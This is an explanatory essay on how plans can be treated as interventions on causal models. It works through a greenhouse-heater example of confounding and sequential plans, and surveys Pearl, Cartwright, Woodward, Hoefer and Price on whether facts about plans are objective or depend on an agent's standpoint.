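# Plans as interventions on a causal model: what it means for an agent to compute a plan

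## Plans, causal models and interventions

A plan is a way of intervening in the world. It can be a sequence of actions, or a rule that chooses each action based on what the planner has observed so far. How the world responds to a plan does not seem to depend on what anyone wants. Filling a greenhouse heater's tank and switching it on raises the chance that the seedlings survive the night, and that chance is the same whether the person who does it wants them to live or die. On this view, there are facts about which plans lead to which outcomes, and an intelligent agent is a physical system that computes some of those facts and acts on them.

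Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, illustrates the claim with a deliberately pointless goal, making paperclips. A policy is the rule form of a plan, a function from observations to actions. Arbital treats how many paperclips a given policy would lead to, and how to find a policy that leads to many, as questions of simple fact. If aliens paid people a million dollars per paperclip, those people would have no special intellectual difficulty with these questions, and they could answer them without valuing paperclips for their own sake.

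Philosophers disagree about how far such facts are independent of the people who use them. That dispute first requires an exact meaning for "would result from", and the theory of causal models is the usual source of one. The theory originated in the 1920s in the work of the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines wrote its most influential modern statements.

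### Variables, mechanisms and the causal graph

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether a night is frosty. Each variable has a mechanism, which is a rule for how its value depends on its direct causes. If the rule involves chance, it gives a probability for each value.

Take a greenhouse with a tray of seedlings and a heater that works only if someone filled its tank that evening. Five variables are enough, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

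- Frost: whether the night is frosty. The probability is 0.5.
- Tank: whether someone filled the tank. So far a caretaker has done so every evening.
- Switch: whether the heater is switched on. So far a rather poor thermostat has worked the switch, turning it on for 90% of frosty nights and 10% of mild ones.
- Heat: whether the heater runs. Here Heat = Tank × Switch, so the heater needs both.
- Survival: whether the seedlings are alive in the morning. The probability is 0.8 on a frosty night with heat, 0.2 on a frosty night without, 0.95 on a mild night with heat and 0.9 on a mild night without.

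The causal graph shows which variables depend on which. An arrow runs from one variable to another when the first appears in the mechanism of the second, so here the arrows run from Frost to Switch and Survival, from Tank and Switch to Heat, and from Heat to Survival. No chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that the graph contains strictly less information than the mechanisms, since an arrow does not show how strong a dependence is or what form it takes. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model omits Heat, Switch becomes a direct cause of Survival, and if it adds soil temperature, Heat may no longer be one.

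A model also leaves out many conditions that the modeler assumes hold. In the encyclopedia's example, a gas grill's flame depends on gas, the igniter and oxygen, but the model omits oxygen because the modeler assumes there is enough. The greenhouse model likewise depends on the assumption that nobody has broken the glass.

Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the probability of any complete course of events. A frosty night on which the thermostat turns on the heater and the seedlings live has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 (the tank is always full, so it contributes a factor of 1). This calculation is ordinary probability, but the model is causal because of how it handles interventions.

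Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding its usual mechanism and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). To work out the consequences in the model, we replace the mechanism for X with the constant x. If the grower disconnects the thermostat and turns on the switch by hand, the factor of 0.9 disappears, and the probability of a frosty night with heat and living seedlings becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrow from Frost to Switch but keeps the arrows out of Switch. Its effects travel only forward along these arrows, so turning on the heater warms the seedlings but does not change the weather.

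Leaving the other mechanisms as they were is a substantive assumption, known as modularity. If the grower had to prop open the greenhouse door to reach the switch, the open door would also change the seedlings' surroundings, and do(Switch = 1) would not correctly describe what the grower did. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* adds the related condition that an intervention on a variable must not work by manipulating other variables in the model. In its example, unscrewing a light bulb counts as an intervention on the light, but flipping the switch does not if the switch is part of the model. So do(Heat = 1) means warming the greenhouse by some means that bypasses both the tank and the switch. The grower usually cannot do this and has to act on Tank and Switch instead.

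### Seeing and doing

Suppose the grower inherits the caretaker's records for 2,000 nights, with the tank always full and the thermostat in charge. On average the records will look like this:

| | Heater ran | Heater did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Frosty nights | 900 nights, survival on 720 | 100 nights, survival on 20 |
| Mild nights | 100 nights, survival on 95 | 900 nights, survival on 810 |
| All nights | 1,000 nights, survival on 815 | 1,000 nights, survival on 830 |

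In the bottom row, survival was 0.815 on heated nights and 0.83 on unheated nights, so anyone who chose by that row would leave the heater off.

Following this advice would greatly reduce survival. With a full tank and frost on half the nights, survival is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875 if the grower turns on the heater every night, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 if the grower never does. Heating helps a lot on frosty nights and a little on mild ones, even though the records make it look slightly harmful.

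The two calculations use the same four survival rates and differ only in the weights. Writing h for the state of the heater and f for the weather:

- Seeing: P(survival | h) = Σ P(survival | f, h) × P(f | h), summed over f
- Doing: P(survival | do(h)) = Σ P(survival | f, h) × P(f), summed over f

Frost is what usually made the heater run, so 90% of the nights when it ran were frosty. The heated nights in the records are therefore mostly hard on seedlings, and the unheated ones mostly easy. Conditioning on the heater preserves this selection, but intervening removes it, because switching the heater on by hand does not make frost more likely. Frosty and frost-free nights then return to weights of 0.5 each. Statisticians call a variable like Frost, which influences both the action and the outcome, a confounder.

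A planner who confuses the two quantities can choose a worse plan. Under the thermostat, survival over all nights was 0.8225. A grower who relied on the bottom row of the table and switched off the heater permanently would reduce survival to 0.55, losing about 27 more trays in every hundred.

More nights of data would not help, because the numbers in the table are already the exact long-run averages. Better statistics would not help either if the caretaker had never recorded the weather. In a hypothetical second greenhouse, frost makes no difference, a coin flip controls the heater, and the heater's fumes do slight damage, so survival on any night is 0.815 with heat and 0.83 without. The two greenhouses would have identical records of heating and survival, yet the grower should heat the first and not the second. *Foundations of Computational Agents* makes the general point that knowing a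 probability distribution is not enough to determine the consequences of actions. The grower also needs an assumption about what causes what, which has to come from outside the distribution.

Observing an action sometimes predicts the same outcome as intervening to perform it. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, states when this holds for an agent that learns from its own logged actions. The agent must take the full state of the system into account, and nothing unobserved may influence both the action and the outcome. In the greenhouse, the survival rate on frosty heated nights is 0.8 however the heater came on, so a grower who has recorded the weather can calculate the effect of heating by averaging the survival rates for frosty and frost-free nights, weighted by how often each kind of night occurs. The grower could also physically break the link between frost and heating, as in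 a randomised trial, where a coin flip decides who gets the treatment and the factors that normally influence treatment no longer do.

### Plans of more than one step

The grower decides in the evening whether to fill the tank and at night, once the thermometer shows whether there is frost, whether to turn on the switch. Pearl and Robins (2013) give the standard definitions in *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, which first appeared in 1995. A plan in the simplest sense is an ordered sequence of settings, do(x₁), do(x₂) and so on, chosen in advance. A conditional plan, or policy, replaces each fixed setting with a function of what the planner has observed. The function may not depend on anything downstream of the action it determines, so the grower cannot make the switch depend on whether the seedlings are alive in the morning.

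The facts about the grower's plans are these:

| Plan | Survival in frost | Survival on mild nights | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank, always heat | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| Fill the tank, heat only in frost | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Fill the tank, never heat | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Do not fill the tank, whatever happens to the switch | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The value of a plan can differ from the sum of the values of its steps. Filling the tank without flipping the switch gains nothing over doing nothing, and neither does flipping the switch when the tank is empty. Doing both gains 0.325. A planner who tested one action at a time, holding the other at zero, would conclude that neither was worth taking.

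The second row needs an intervention other than setting a variable to a constant. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (Tian, 2012) describes four options. Leaving a variable alone keeps its usual mechanism. A fixed intervention replaces that mechanism with a constant, a conditional one replaces it with a rule g(c), where c is a set of earlier observations, and a random one replaces it with a probability distribution that the planner chooses, which may also depend on c. To represent a replacement in the graph, one removes every arrow into the variable and then draws a new arrow from each observation the new mechanism uses. "Heat only in frost" therefore removes the thermostat's arrow from Frost to Switch and draws another in the same place. The new mechanism turns the switch on in every frost and never on a mild night, whereas the thermostat turned it on in 90% of frosts and on 10% of mild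 nights.

If the grower heats only in frost, the arrow from frost to heating returns, and so does the confounding. The grower's records will show survival of 0.8 on heated nights and 0.9 on unheated ones, and a successor who takes that difference as the heater's effect will think even worse of the heater than the first grower had reason to. Good policies often respond to danger, so the actions they call for appear in the records together with the danger.

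All of this fits one general form. For any policy π,

P(outcome | do(π)) = Σ [the mechanisms of the variables the planner does not control] × [the rules that π puts in place of the mechanisms the planner does control],

where the terms in brackets are products of probabilities and the sum runs over every course of events that ends in the outcome. A statement of this form is a fact about a plan.

### Choosing among plans

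To choose a plan using the numbers in the last table, a planner also needs a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes and so represents the planner's goals. The expected utility of a policy π is the average score of its outcomes, weighted by P(outcome | do(π)), and the standard rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* likewise separates prediction from preference, describing an agent that selects means based on the ends it predicts and its preferences over ends.

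If living seedlings are all that counts, the grower should fill the tank and heat every night. Looking at the thermometer is then useless, because heat does some good on every kind of night and the reading would not change what the grower does. This is slightly surprising, since the textbook view is that an agent facing uncertainty cannot just plan a fixed sequence of steps. Now suppose that fuel costs c per night and a living tray is worth 1. Always heating is worth 0.875 − c, and heating only in frost is worth 0.85 − c/2, since half the nights need no fuel. When c is between 0.05 and 0.6, the conditional plan is better than both always heating and leaving the tank empty.

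The survival probabilities stay the same throughout. A neighbour who wants the seedlings dead can use the same table and choose to leave the tank empty. In formal terms, the claim about plans is that the planner's preferences enter through the utility function, while P(outcome | do(π)) is the same for every utility function.

### Learning about plans from other people's records

Planners learn much of what they know about plans by watching other agents, whose reasons for acting are often unrecorded. Pearl and Robins studied when such observations are enough to predict a plan's effects.

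In one example, a physician prescribes an AIDS patient a dose X₁ of bactrim, a drug that prevents a common infection called PCP and may also prevent death in other ways. Later, a second physician notes whether the patient has had episodes of PCP (Z) and prescribes a second dose X₂ based on Z and X₁. Y is the patient's survival. Two other variables are hidden: the patient's earlier history of PCP, which the first physician consulted but nobody recorded for the analysis, and the patient's underlying immune status, which affects both PCP and survival. The question is how likely a new patient is to survive if the doses are x₁ and then x₂, regardless of what happens in between.

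Comparing past patients who happened to get those doses repeats the grower's mistake, since PCP influenced the second dose and is also a sign of a weak immune system. The usual remedy is to analyze patients with PCP and patients without it separately. But the first dose affects PCP, so this holds constant something through which the first dose may have its effects, which textbooks on experimental design strongly warn against. Adjusting for Z therefore seems necessary for estimating the effect of the second dose but forbidden for estimating the effect of the first.

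The way out is a formula that uses Z at one step only:

P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ P(y | z, x₁, x₂) × P(z | x₁), summed over z.

The formula takes the patients who received both doses and averages the survival rates of those with PCP and those without, weighting each rate by that group's share of everyone who received the first dose. Naive conditioning would instead use each group's share of the patients who received both doses, which the second physician's choices have skewed. As in the greenhouse example, the formula corrects the weights. It contains neither of the hidden variables, so the analyst can compute the plan's effect without having measured them.

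Pearl and Robins also prove a general test for whether the records suffice to compute a plan's effect. The test goes through the actions in order and, for each one, requires a set of recorded variables that the action does not affect. Together with the earlier actions and the variables already chosen, this set must account for every association between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect, with later actions set by the plan. If such a set exists at each step, the records suffice, and a formula of the same form gives the plan's effect. As long as no step uses more variables than it requires, an early choice cannot make the search fail when a different choice would have let it succeed. The effects of some plans that fail the test can still be computed in other ways.

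The effects of policies that react to observations are harder to determine from records. Tian returns to the same medical example and concludes that the records determine the effect of any two fixed doses, but not the effect of a policy that adjusts the second dose to Z. The result of such a policy depends on how often PCP would occur if someone set the first dose from outside. The records can't show this because the unrecorded history influenced both the first dose and the later PCP, so the dose's effect on PCP can't be separated from the history's. A trial that assigned the doses at random could measure the effect of the reactive policy.

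Pearl and Robins's definition of what can be computed from records also assumes that every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring. The greenhouse doesn't meet this condition, because the caretaker filled the tank every evening. The tank was never empty in the 2,000 nights, so no formula can recover the effect of leaving it empty from the records alone. The figure of 0.55 depends on the mechanism Heat = Tank × Switch, which the grower knows from how heaters work. Given that mechanism, the rest of the calculation uses the unheated nights in the records.

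Perhaps the main practical attraction of causal models for a planner is that they can combine separately learned mechanisms to predict the effects of combinations of actions nobody has tried. Madapathi tested this in simulated systems whose true behaviour was known. A program simulated each candidate action a few steps ahead, rejected those it predicted to be unsafe and picked the most promising of the rest. In one version of the test, each action set two variables at once, although the models had been trained on actions that set only one. Safety violations were scored on a scale where 0 is the rate for a planner that simulates the true system and 1 is the rate for a planner that ignores its actions' effects. A model with a separate mechanism for each of ten variables scored 0.18, and the best model without that structure scored 0.28. The advantage depended on having the right variables.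 When the causal model had to learn its own, it scored 0.73, worse than every rival. These were small artificial systems, and the paper withdraws a far larger claim made in its earlier version, so the result illustrates the idea more than it establishes how useful it is.

### What the formalism leaves open

Given a set of variables and their mechanisms, P(outcome | do(plan)) is a matter of arithmetic. The disagreements concern what surrounds the arithmetic.

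The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention, in the modern sense, as a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way and has no essential connection with human action. A branch that falls on the switch intervenes on it just as a hand does. This suggests that facts about plans are objective, in that they would hold even if there were no planners. But somebody chose to describe the greenhouse with those five variables, and Cohen (2022) objects that existing frameworks give no guidance on which variables to choose, or on which behaviours and physical changes should count as interventions. If the answers to these questions depend on who is asking, the facts about plans may also depend on who is asking.

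The grower who multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 is clearly computing such a fact. The thermostat also responds to frost in a way that tends to keep seedlings alive, but nothing inside it represents seedlings or what would happen if it did something else. Many systems fall between the two, and the formal picture does not say where planning begins. It also treats the action as coming from outside the model, whereas any real planner is part of the world it is trying to predict.

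If planners can use the same facts whatever their utility functions, then skill at computing those facts might serve almost any goal, which is the idea behind the orthogonality thesis. The facts might also lead planners with different goals to take the same steps. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* holds that widely different goals can lead to highly similar strategies. For example, a grower who wants live seedlings and a lodger who wants a warm place to sleep will both fill the tank, though the neighbour who wants the seedlings dead will not.

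## The case that facts about plans are objective

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, gave the classic argument that some strategies are objectively better than others at producing a given result. She starts from a letter she received from TIAA, a company that sells life insurance to college teachers. TIAA's customers live longer, on average, than those of ordinary insurers, but the company conceded that it would not be true to say she would live longer if she bought a policy.

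Cartwright's point is that the claim is either true or false, even if TIAA is mistaken about it. In her other example, French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps was a good way to stop malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets was useless. She argues that this was true whatever the builders' theories were, whether or not they wanted to control malaria, and whatever the spraying cost. A strategy that is good in this "pre-utility sense," as she calls it, is good at bringing about a goal, whether or not the goal is worth the trouble. In the notation of causal models, P(outcome | do(plan)) covers this part of a decision, and the utility function does not.

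### Three senses of "objective"

A fact about a plan might be objective in that it does not depend on what anyone wants. A grower and a neighbour who hopes the seedlings die then face the same survival rates. The fact might also be independent of what anyone believes about it, so a heater does not become harmful because a grower misreads the records and thinks it is. Or it might be independent of any agent's standpoint, and so would hold even in a world where nothing acted or could act.

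A fact can hold regardless of what anyone wants or believes and still depend on a standpoint. For example, a mushroom can be poisonous to people whatever they want or believe, but this fact is about its effect on human bodies.

The malaria example supports the view that facts about plans don't depend on what anyone wants or believes, since burying blankets would not have worked however confident people were in it. It gives much weaker support to the view that these facts don't depend on a standpoint. Perspectivalists think causal facts hold only relative to the standpoint of a possible agent, and they can accept everything the canal builders discovered, because a strategy is something an agent adopts.

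### Why association is not enough

Bertrand Russell argued that the only laws are laws of association, which state how often things occur together. If he was right, the difference between effective and ineffective strategies would have to lie in those frequencies. But the obvious test, which counts a strategy S as effective for a goal G when P(G | S) > P(G), misclassifies some strategies. Buying a TIAA policy passes, although it does nothing for one's health. Heating the greenhouse helps, but it fails the test because survival in the records was 0.815 on heated nights and 0.8225 overall.

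In both cases the strategy tends to occur together with other causes of the outcome. Cartwright therefore compares only situations that are alike in all the other causes. Slightly simplified, her condition is:

C causes E if and only if P(E | C, K) > P(E | K) for every K,

where each K is one complete combination of the other causes of E. In the greenhouse records frost is the only other cause that varies, so there are two situations to check. On frosty nights, survival was 0.8 with the heater running and 0.74 overall. On mild nights it was 0.95 with the heater running and 0.905 overall. Heat raises the probability of survival in both, so by this condition it is a cause of survival.

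A planner often has to choose before knowing which K holds. For that case Cartwright weights each K by its probability:

S is effective for G if and only if Σ P(G | S, K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K).

For heating every night, the left side is 0.875 and the right side is 0.8225, which is the survival rate under the thermostat. The left side is the formula for the effect of an intervention in a causal model, with the weather as K. Once someone has decided what belongs in K, every probability in the formula can come from ordinary statistics.

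Cartwright's argument depends on that decision. K has to include every other cause, because leaving out frost makes the heater look harmful. It also has to leave out factors that are not causes. Her example is a real dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley. The school rejected women more often than men overall, but in most of its 85 departments women did about as well as men, and in some they did better. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. People accept this as a defence against the charge of discrimination because applying to an overcrowded department is the kind of thing that causes rejection. If the gap had disappeared only when applicants were sorted by how well they could roller-skate, nobody would have accepted that as a defence, even though the arithmetic could have been the same.

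Cartwright argues that a correlation involving roller skating can pass any statistical test people are willing to demand, and can remain stable over time and across random samples. Someone who still says that the correlation is an accident of limited data, and that the true probabilities would not show it, needs a reason. The obvious reason is that skating does not cause rejection.

K must also exclude steps between the cause and its effect, just as it had to exclude PCP when the question was the effect of the first dose of bactrim. A different problem arises when the greenhouse tank is empty. The switch then does nothing, so flipping it does not raise the chance of survival in *every* situation. Cartwright's condition, read literally, therefore implies that flipping the switch is not a cause of survival. She deals with such cases by including the combination of factors in the cause. For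 example, an acid or an alkali alone may kill, while the two together may do no harm, so the true causal law is that acid without alkali causes death. Similarly, the cause of survival is flipping the switch of a heater that has fuel.

All of these choices require knowing what causes what, which frequencies alone do not show. Cartwright concludes that "the objectivity of strategies requires the objectivity of causal laws." She does not offer her condition as a definition of causation, because the idea of a cause appears on both sides of it. She also accepts that two worlds could have all the same laws of association but different causal laws. The two greenhouses with identical records are a small-scale example.

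Cartwright has a strong argument against Russell, but its conclusion is only that if strategies are objectively effective or ineffective, then the causal laws behind them are objective in the same sense. Cartwright herself claims more, writing that our interests and the information we focus on are irrelevant to which causal laws are true. A perspectivalist can agree that no particular person's interests matter and still say that effectiveness is relative to possible agents, and that causal laws are therefore relative to them too.

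### Interventions without people

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionism is a better basis for independence from a standpoint, because it does not start from strategies. Its core idea is that X causes Y, in given circumstances, if some ideal intervention on X would change Y. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y is a process I that meets four conditions:

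- I alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- I has no cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for those on the path from I through X to Y.

A freely chosen action is not necessarily an intervention. If patients recover because being given a pill encourages them, while the drug in it does nothing, then giving them the pill fails the second condition. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match it, that action fails the third. The needle will still predict storms, however freely the experimenter chose to move it, because the air pressure influenced the choice and also brings the storms.

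The grower who heats only in frost fails the third condition too, because frost prompts the heating and also harms the seedlings. So a good conditional plan need not consist of ideal interventions. Ideal interventions serve to define what each mechanism does. For example, the effect of heat is the difference in survival between an intervention that turns the heat on and one that turns it off. This difference is 0.6 on frosty nights and 0.05 on mild ones. A planner can then combine the mechanisms to predict the results of actions that are not ideal interventions.

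The four conditions apply equally well where no person could intervene. The moon's gravity causes tides, although nobody can change the moon's mass. The encyclopedia suggests that an intervention need not be physically possible, as long as a well-supported theory can describe the change coherently and determine what would follow. The theory of gravity can do this for a lighter moon.

Critics object that this is circular. Interventionism explains causation in terms of interventions, but an intervention must itself cause a change in X, and the other conditions it must meet also mention causes. *Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis* groups Cartwright's account with Woodward's because both use causal notions to analyse causation. Woodward accepts that his account does not reduce causation to anything non-causal. He answers that the circularity is harmless, because deciding whether something is an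 intervention on X with respect to Y requires knowing about other causal relations, but not whether X causes Y. A grower who lets a coin decide when to run the heater must know that frost does not influence the coin and that the coin affects the seedlings only through the heater. The grower does not need to know whether heat helps, and so can use the coin to find out.

Interventionism also differs from rival theories about which things are causes, which a merely circular definition could not do. If watering a plant would have kept it alive, interventionism implies that the gardener's failure to water it was a cause of its death. On theories that require a cause to transmit something like energy or momentum to its effect, the failure was not a cause, because an omission transmits nothing.

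Woodward's answer explains well how people can learn about causes by experiment, but it is less useful against perspectivalism. He defines an intervention in terms of causes, without mentioning agents. If causal facts hold only relative to a possible agent's standpoint, then so do facts about interventions. Interventionism lets us state causal claims without referring to agents, but it leaves open whether those claims would be true if there could be no agents.

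### Objective probability without basic causal laws

Many philosophers who follow David Hume want to avoid causal laws of the kind Cartwright defends. On a Humean view, the world consists of particular events, and laws and causes are only patterns in those events. In *Humean Effective Strategies*, Carl Hoefer (2003) defends a Humean account of objective probability against Cartwright's argument. He claims that we can make better sense of effective strategies in terms of mechanisms, or what Cartwright later called nomological machines, than in terms of causal laws. A nomological machine is a reasonably stable arrangement of parts that together produce regular behaviour. A toaster is one, and pushing its lever is a good way to brown bread because of how the toaster is put together. Hoefer argues that, given such arrangements and the objective probabilities that go with them, we don't need causal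 laws or powers as basic ingredients of the world to make sense of effective strategies.

Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, proposes that objective probabilities depend entirely on the totality of actual events, so two worlds with different objective chances must also differ in what happens. Accepting this does not require a Humean view of laws or causation.

If Hoefer is right, effective strategies no longer show that causal laws are among the basic ingredients of the world, which was the most ambitious part of Cartwright's conclusion. Her starting point survives, because on Hoefer's view, too, the oil was a good strategy whatever the canal builders wanted or believed, since neither the arrangement of the swamp nor the whole history of malaria depends on their attitudes. Her point that raw frequencies mislead also survives, since the planner still has to find the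 arrangement whose probabilities matter. Hoefer's reply seems incomplete here, because describing a nomological machine as parts that act together and *produce* something uses causal language. Someone who wanted to eliminate causes altogether would have to describe the machine without that language, which a theory of chance that is neutral about causation does not do.

Another way to avoid causal laws is to appeal to what *would* happen if one adopted the strategy. Cartwright considered this in 1979 and answered that any such account must agree with hers about which factors to hold fixed. Hedden (2023) holds that a decision theory based on what would happen differs from one based on causation and is better, but Gallow disagrees in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Facts about plans may not depend much on who is right, because they are already about what would happen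 if someone carried the plan out.

### Plans that change what they rely on

Thirty years after her original paper, Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, called her own argument "badly flawed", although she still thought its conclusion was correct. She now thought her mistake was to assume that a good test of whether A causes R is also a good way to predict what will happen when someone uses A to get R. The test keeps the other causes and all the causal laws fixed, which people rarely manage to do when they act.

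California, for example, reduced class sizes across the whole state within a short time, in order to improve reading. Halving classes takes twice as many teachers and classrooms, and there were not enough qualified teachers or rooms to be had. The harm from poor teachers and poor facilities offset the benefit of smaller classes, and reading scores did not improve as intended. Cartwright's revised condition for an effective strategy allows for such changes:

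P′(R | A, L) > P(R | not-A, K).

K is the situation if nobody acts, L is the situation the action creates, and P′ is the probability distribution after someone acts. The old condition used K and P on both sides.

She also argues that a strategy can work without a causal law connecting the action to the result. When her husband, Stuart Hampshire, was retiring from Oxford and considering a job at Stanford, he assured her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She says he was right, because he would buy it by becoming a professor in California, away from the damp air of the Thames Valley. An ideal intervention that gave him the policy and changed nothing else would not have lengthened his life. But his plan included the move, and the association between TIAA policies and long life was a reliable guide to whether that plan would work.

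On this later view, most causal laws hold because of a nomological machine, the arrangement behind the law. Pressing one lever makes toast and pressing a similar one makes a car accelerate, and nobody can tell which will happen without knowing what the lever belongs to. Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, describe two ways a planner can go wrong by relying on an established causal law. The arrangement behind it may change over time, or the planner may try to use the law somewhere with a different arrangement. They grant that a relationship that holds steady under Woodward's interventions is a genuine causal law, but say this does not ensure that the structure supporting it will last. Cartwright, in *Modularity*, also doubts that one cause can always be varied without disturbing the other laws, an assumption built into the greenhouse model for each of its variables.

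Long plans are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose the grower's assistant has always covered the seedlings with fleece at night, but nobody recorded it. The grower begins heating every night. At first survival is 0.875, as the records imply. After a few weeks the assistant notices that the greenhouse is always warm and stops using the fleece. If survival on heated nights without fleece is 0.6 in frost and 0.9 otherwise, the average drops to 0.75. The calculation from the records was therefore wrong for most of the winter, though right for the first nights, because the plan changed the conditions under which the records were made.

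The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy. Regularities in an economy arise from many people's decisions, and a policy that relies on a regularity can change those decisions so that the regularity no longer holds.

The results of long plans are still matters of fact. There is a fact about how many seedlings will survive the winter if the grower heats every night, and it is as independent of the grower's wants as the fact about a single night. The assistant's beliefs are among the causes of survival, but the grower cannot make the plan succeed by believing that it will. The fact about the whole winter is much harder to find out, because the grower must know how each stage of the plan changes the mechanisms that later stages rely on, and records made under the old arrangement may contain nothing about the new one.

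Some plans aim to change the arrangement itself. Cartwright and Efstathiou take an example from John Stuart Mill. Many of his contemporaries thought it was a law that women were poor leaders. Even if the pattern had held for centuries, it depended on how society brought women up and what it allowed them to do. It would therefore have been wrong to use it to predict what would happen if girls had the same education and experience as boys.

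The grower could add the fleece and the assistant's habits to the causal model of the greenhouse, but Cartwright does not think this approach works in general. This is because writing whole arrangements into the conditions of causal laws would produce an endless, unsystematic list and obscure the fact that people can build new arrangements with new laws. She recommends learning what the parts of an arrangement can do, how they work together and what would stop them. This knowledge applies in more places than a causal law, but it often lets us predict less. A magnet will attract a metal earring that has fallen between the floorboards of any house, but whether the earring comes out depends on how firmly it is stuck.

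## The case that they depend on an agent's standpoint

Cartwright argued that because some strategies are effective, there must be objective causal laws. Perspectivalists also start from effective strategies, but conclude that causal facts hold only relative to the standpoint of a possible agent. One of their arguments is that the basic laws of physics do not distinguish causes from effects. Another is that a modeller has to choose the variables and decide what counts as setting them.

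### Physics without causes

In "On the Notion of Cause" (1912), Russell observed that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy. He said physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none. As Jenann Ismael describes his point in *Causation, perspective and agency*, the closest things to causal relations in physics are laws that relate the state of the whole world at one time to its state at another and work the same way in both directions of time.

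Causal claims differ from laws like Newton's in two ways. "The heater kept the seedlings alive" mentions only one small part of the evening's conditions, but under those laws only a complete physical state, including everything that could reach the greenhouse before dawn, determines what happens by morning. The causal claim also runs in one direction, from evening to morning, whereas the laws determine either state from the other.

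A puck sliding on frictionless ice shows why this matters for plans. It is now at the 10-metre mark, moving at 2 metres per second, so its position after t seconds is 10 + 2t metres. The formula also works for negative t, and it puts the puck at 8 metres one second ago. Suppose the puck were instead moving at 3 metres per second at the same mark. If nothing pushed it, it would be at 13 metres one second from now and would have been at 7 metres one second ago. Changing the puck's present speed in the formula therefore changes its past as well as its future.

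A planner who wants to know what a push would do does not reason like this. The planner leaves the puck's past alone and lets only its future change, which requires a break in the motion at the present moment. But one could also put in a break that leaves the future alone and changes the past:

| | One second ago | Now | One second from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 8 m | 10 m | 12 m |
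| Different speed, no push | 7 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| Push now, past kept | 8 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| Push now, future kept | 7 m | 10 m | 12 m |

In the last row, the puck arrives at 3 metres per second and a push slows it to 2. The laws of motion allow all four histories and give no reason to choose the third row over the fourth as the answer to "what if someone pushed the puck?" Yet an intervention in a causal model always works like the third row, because its effects travel only forward in time. If the laws treat both directions of time alike, the rule that the past stays fixed must come from something other than the laws.

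Someone who accepts this can still keep the concept of causation. Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, agrees that causation is not a relation of fundamental physics but holds that people cannot do without it in practice. *Causation in Physics*, a book in a Cambridge series, takes the opposing side, arguing that experimental physicists' effective strategies depend on causal mastery of natural phenomena. A perspectivalist can accept this argument too, since experimenters are agents.

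### The deliberator's distinction

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929, in "General Propositions and Causality", that the difference between cause and effect arises from the situation of someone deliberating. Such a person treats the choice as open and traces the consequences of each option forward in time. An onlooker may treat an action as evidence of what came before it, but the person deciding cannot. For example, a neighbour who sees the grower walking to the switch may infer that there is frost, but the grower learns nothing about the weather from a choice not yet made. On Ramsey's view, removing the arrow from Frost to Switch represents how the decision looks to the person making it.

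In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes builds a similar idea into an account of causation. In her example, Tamsin's taking an umbrella causes her to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry is good enough grounds for believing that she will stay dry. On this account, causal knowledge is useful because people can use it to work out what they may expect if they decide one way or the other.

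Peter Menzies and Huw Price, in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993), held that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They compared causation to colour. Being red is, roughly, looking red to normal observers in normal light, so colour depends on human vision but not on what anyone wants. On their view, causation depends in the same way on the ability to intervene.

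Woodward objected that this makes causation too subjective and too human. According to Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, he also complained that Menzies and Price did not explain what it means for people to "project" causation onto the world. One worry is that there would be no causes in a world without people. The comparison with colour partly answers this, because it suggests that causation requires only a possible agent. A tomato in a closed box is still red, because it would look red if someone opened the box. Likewise, the moon caused tides before anyone existed, in the sense that any agent able to move it could have changed them by doing so.

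Price's later theory, causal perspectivalism, replaces human abilities with an abstract description of a deliberating agent. In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argues that people often discover that a concept depends on a standpoint when they realise that creatures in other circumstances would apply it to different things. For example, people in Norway and New Zealand use "up" for nearly opposite directions. Causation depends on the agent's orientation in time. Humans know much more about the past than about the future, and they act towards the future. A creature oriented the other way would hold fixed what we call the future, and for that creature the last row of the table would show the effect of a push.

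Price also answers Woodward this way. He calls interventions a "Trojan Horse" for people who think causation is objective. He argues that the notion of an intervention gets its direction in time from the position of the agents who use it, even though the definition does not mention agents.

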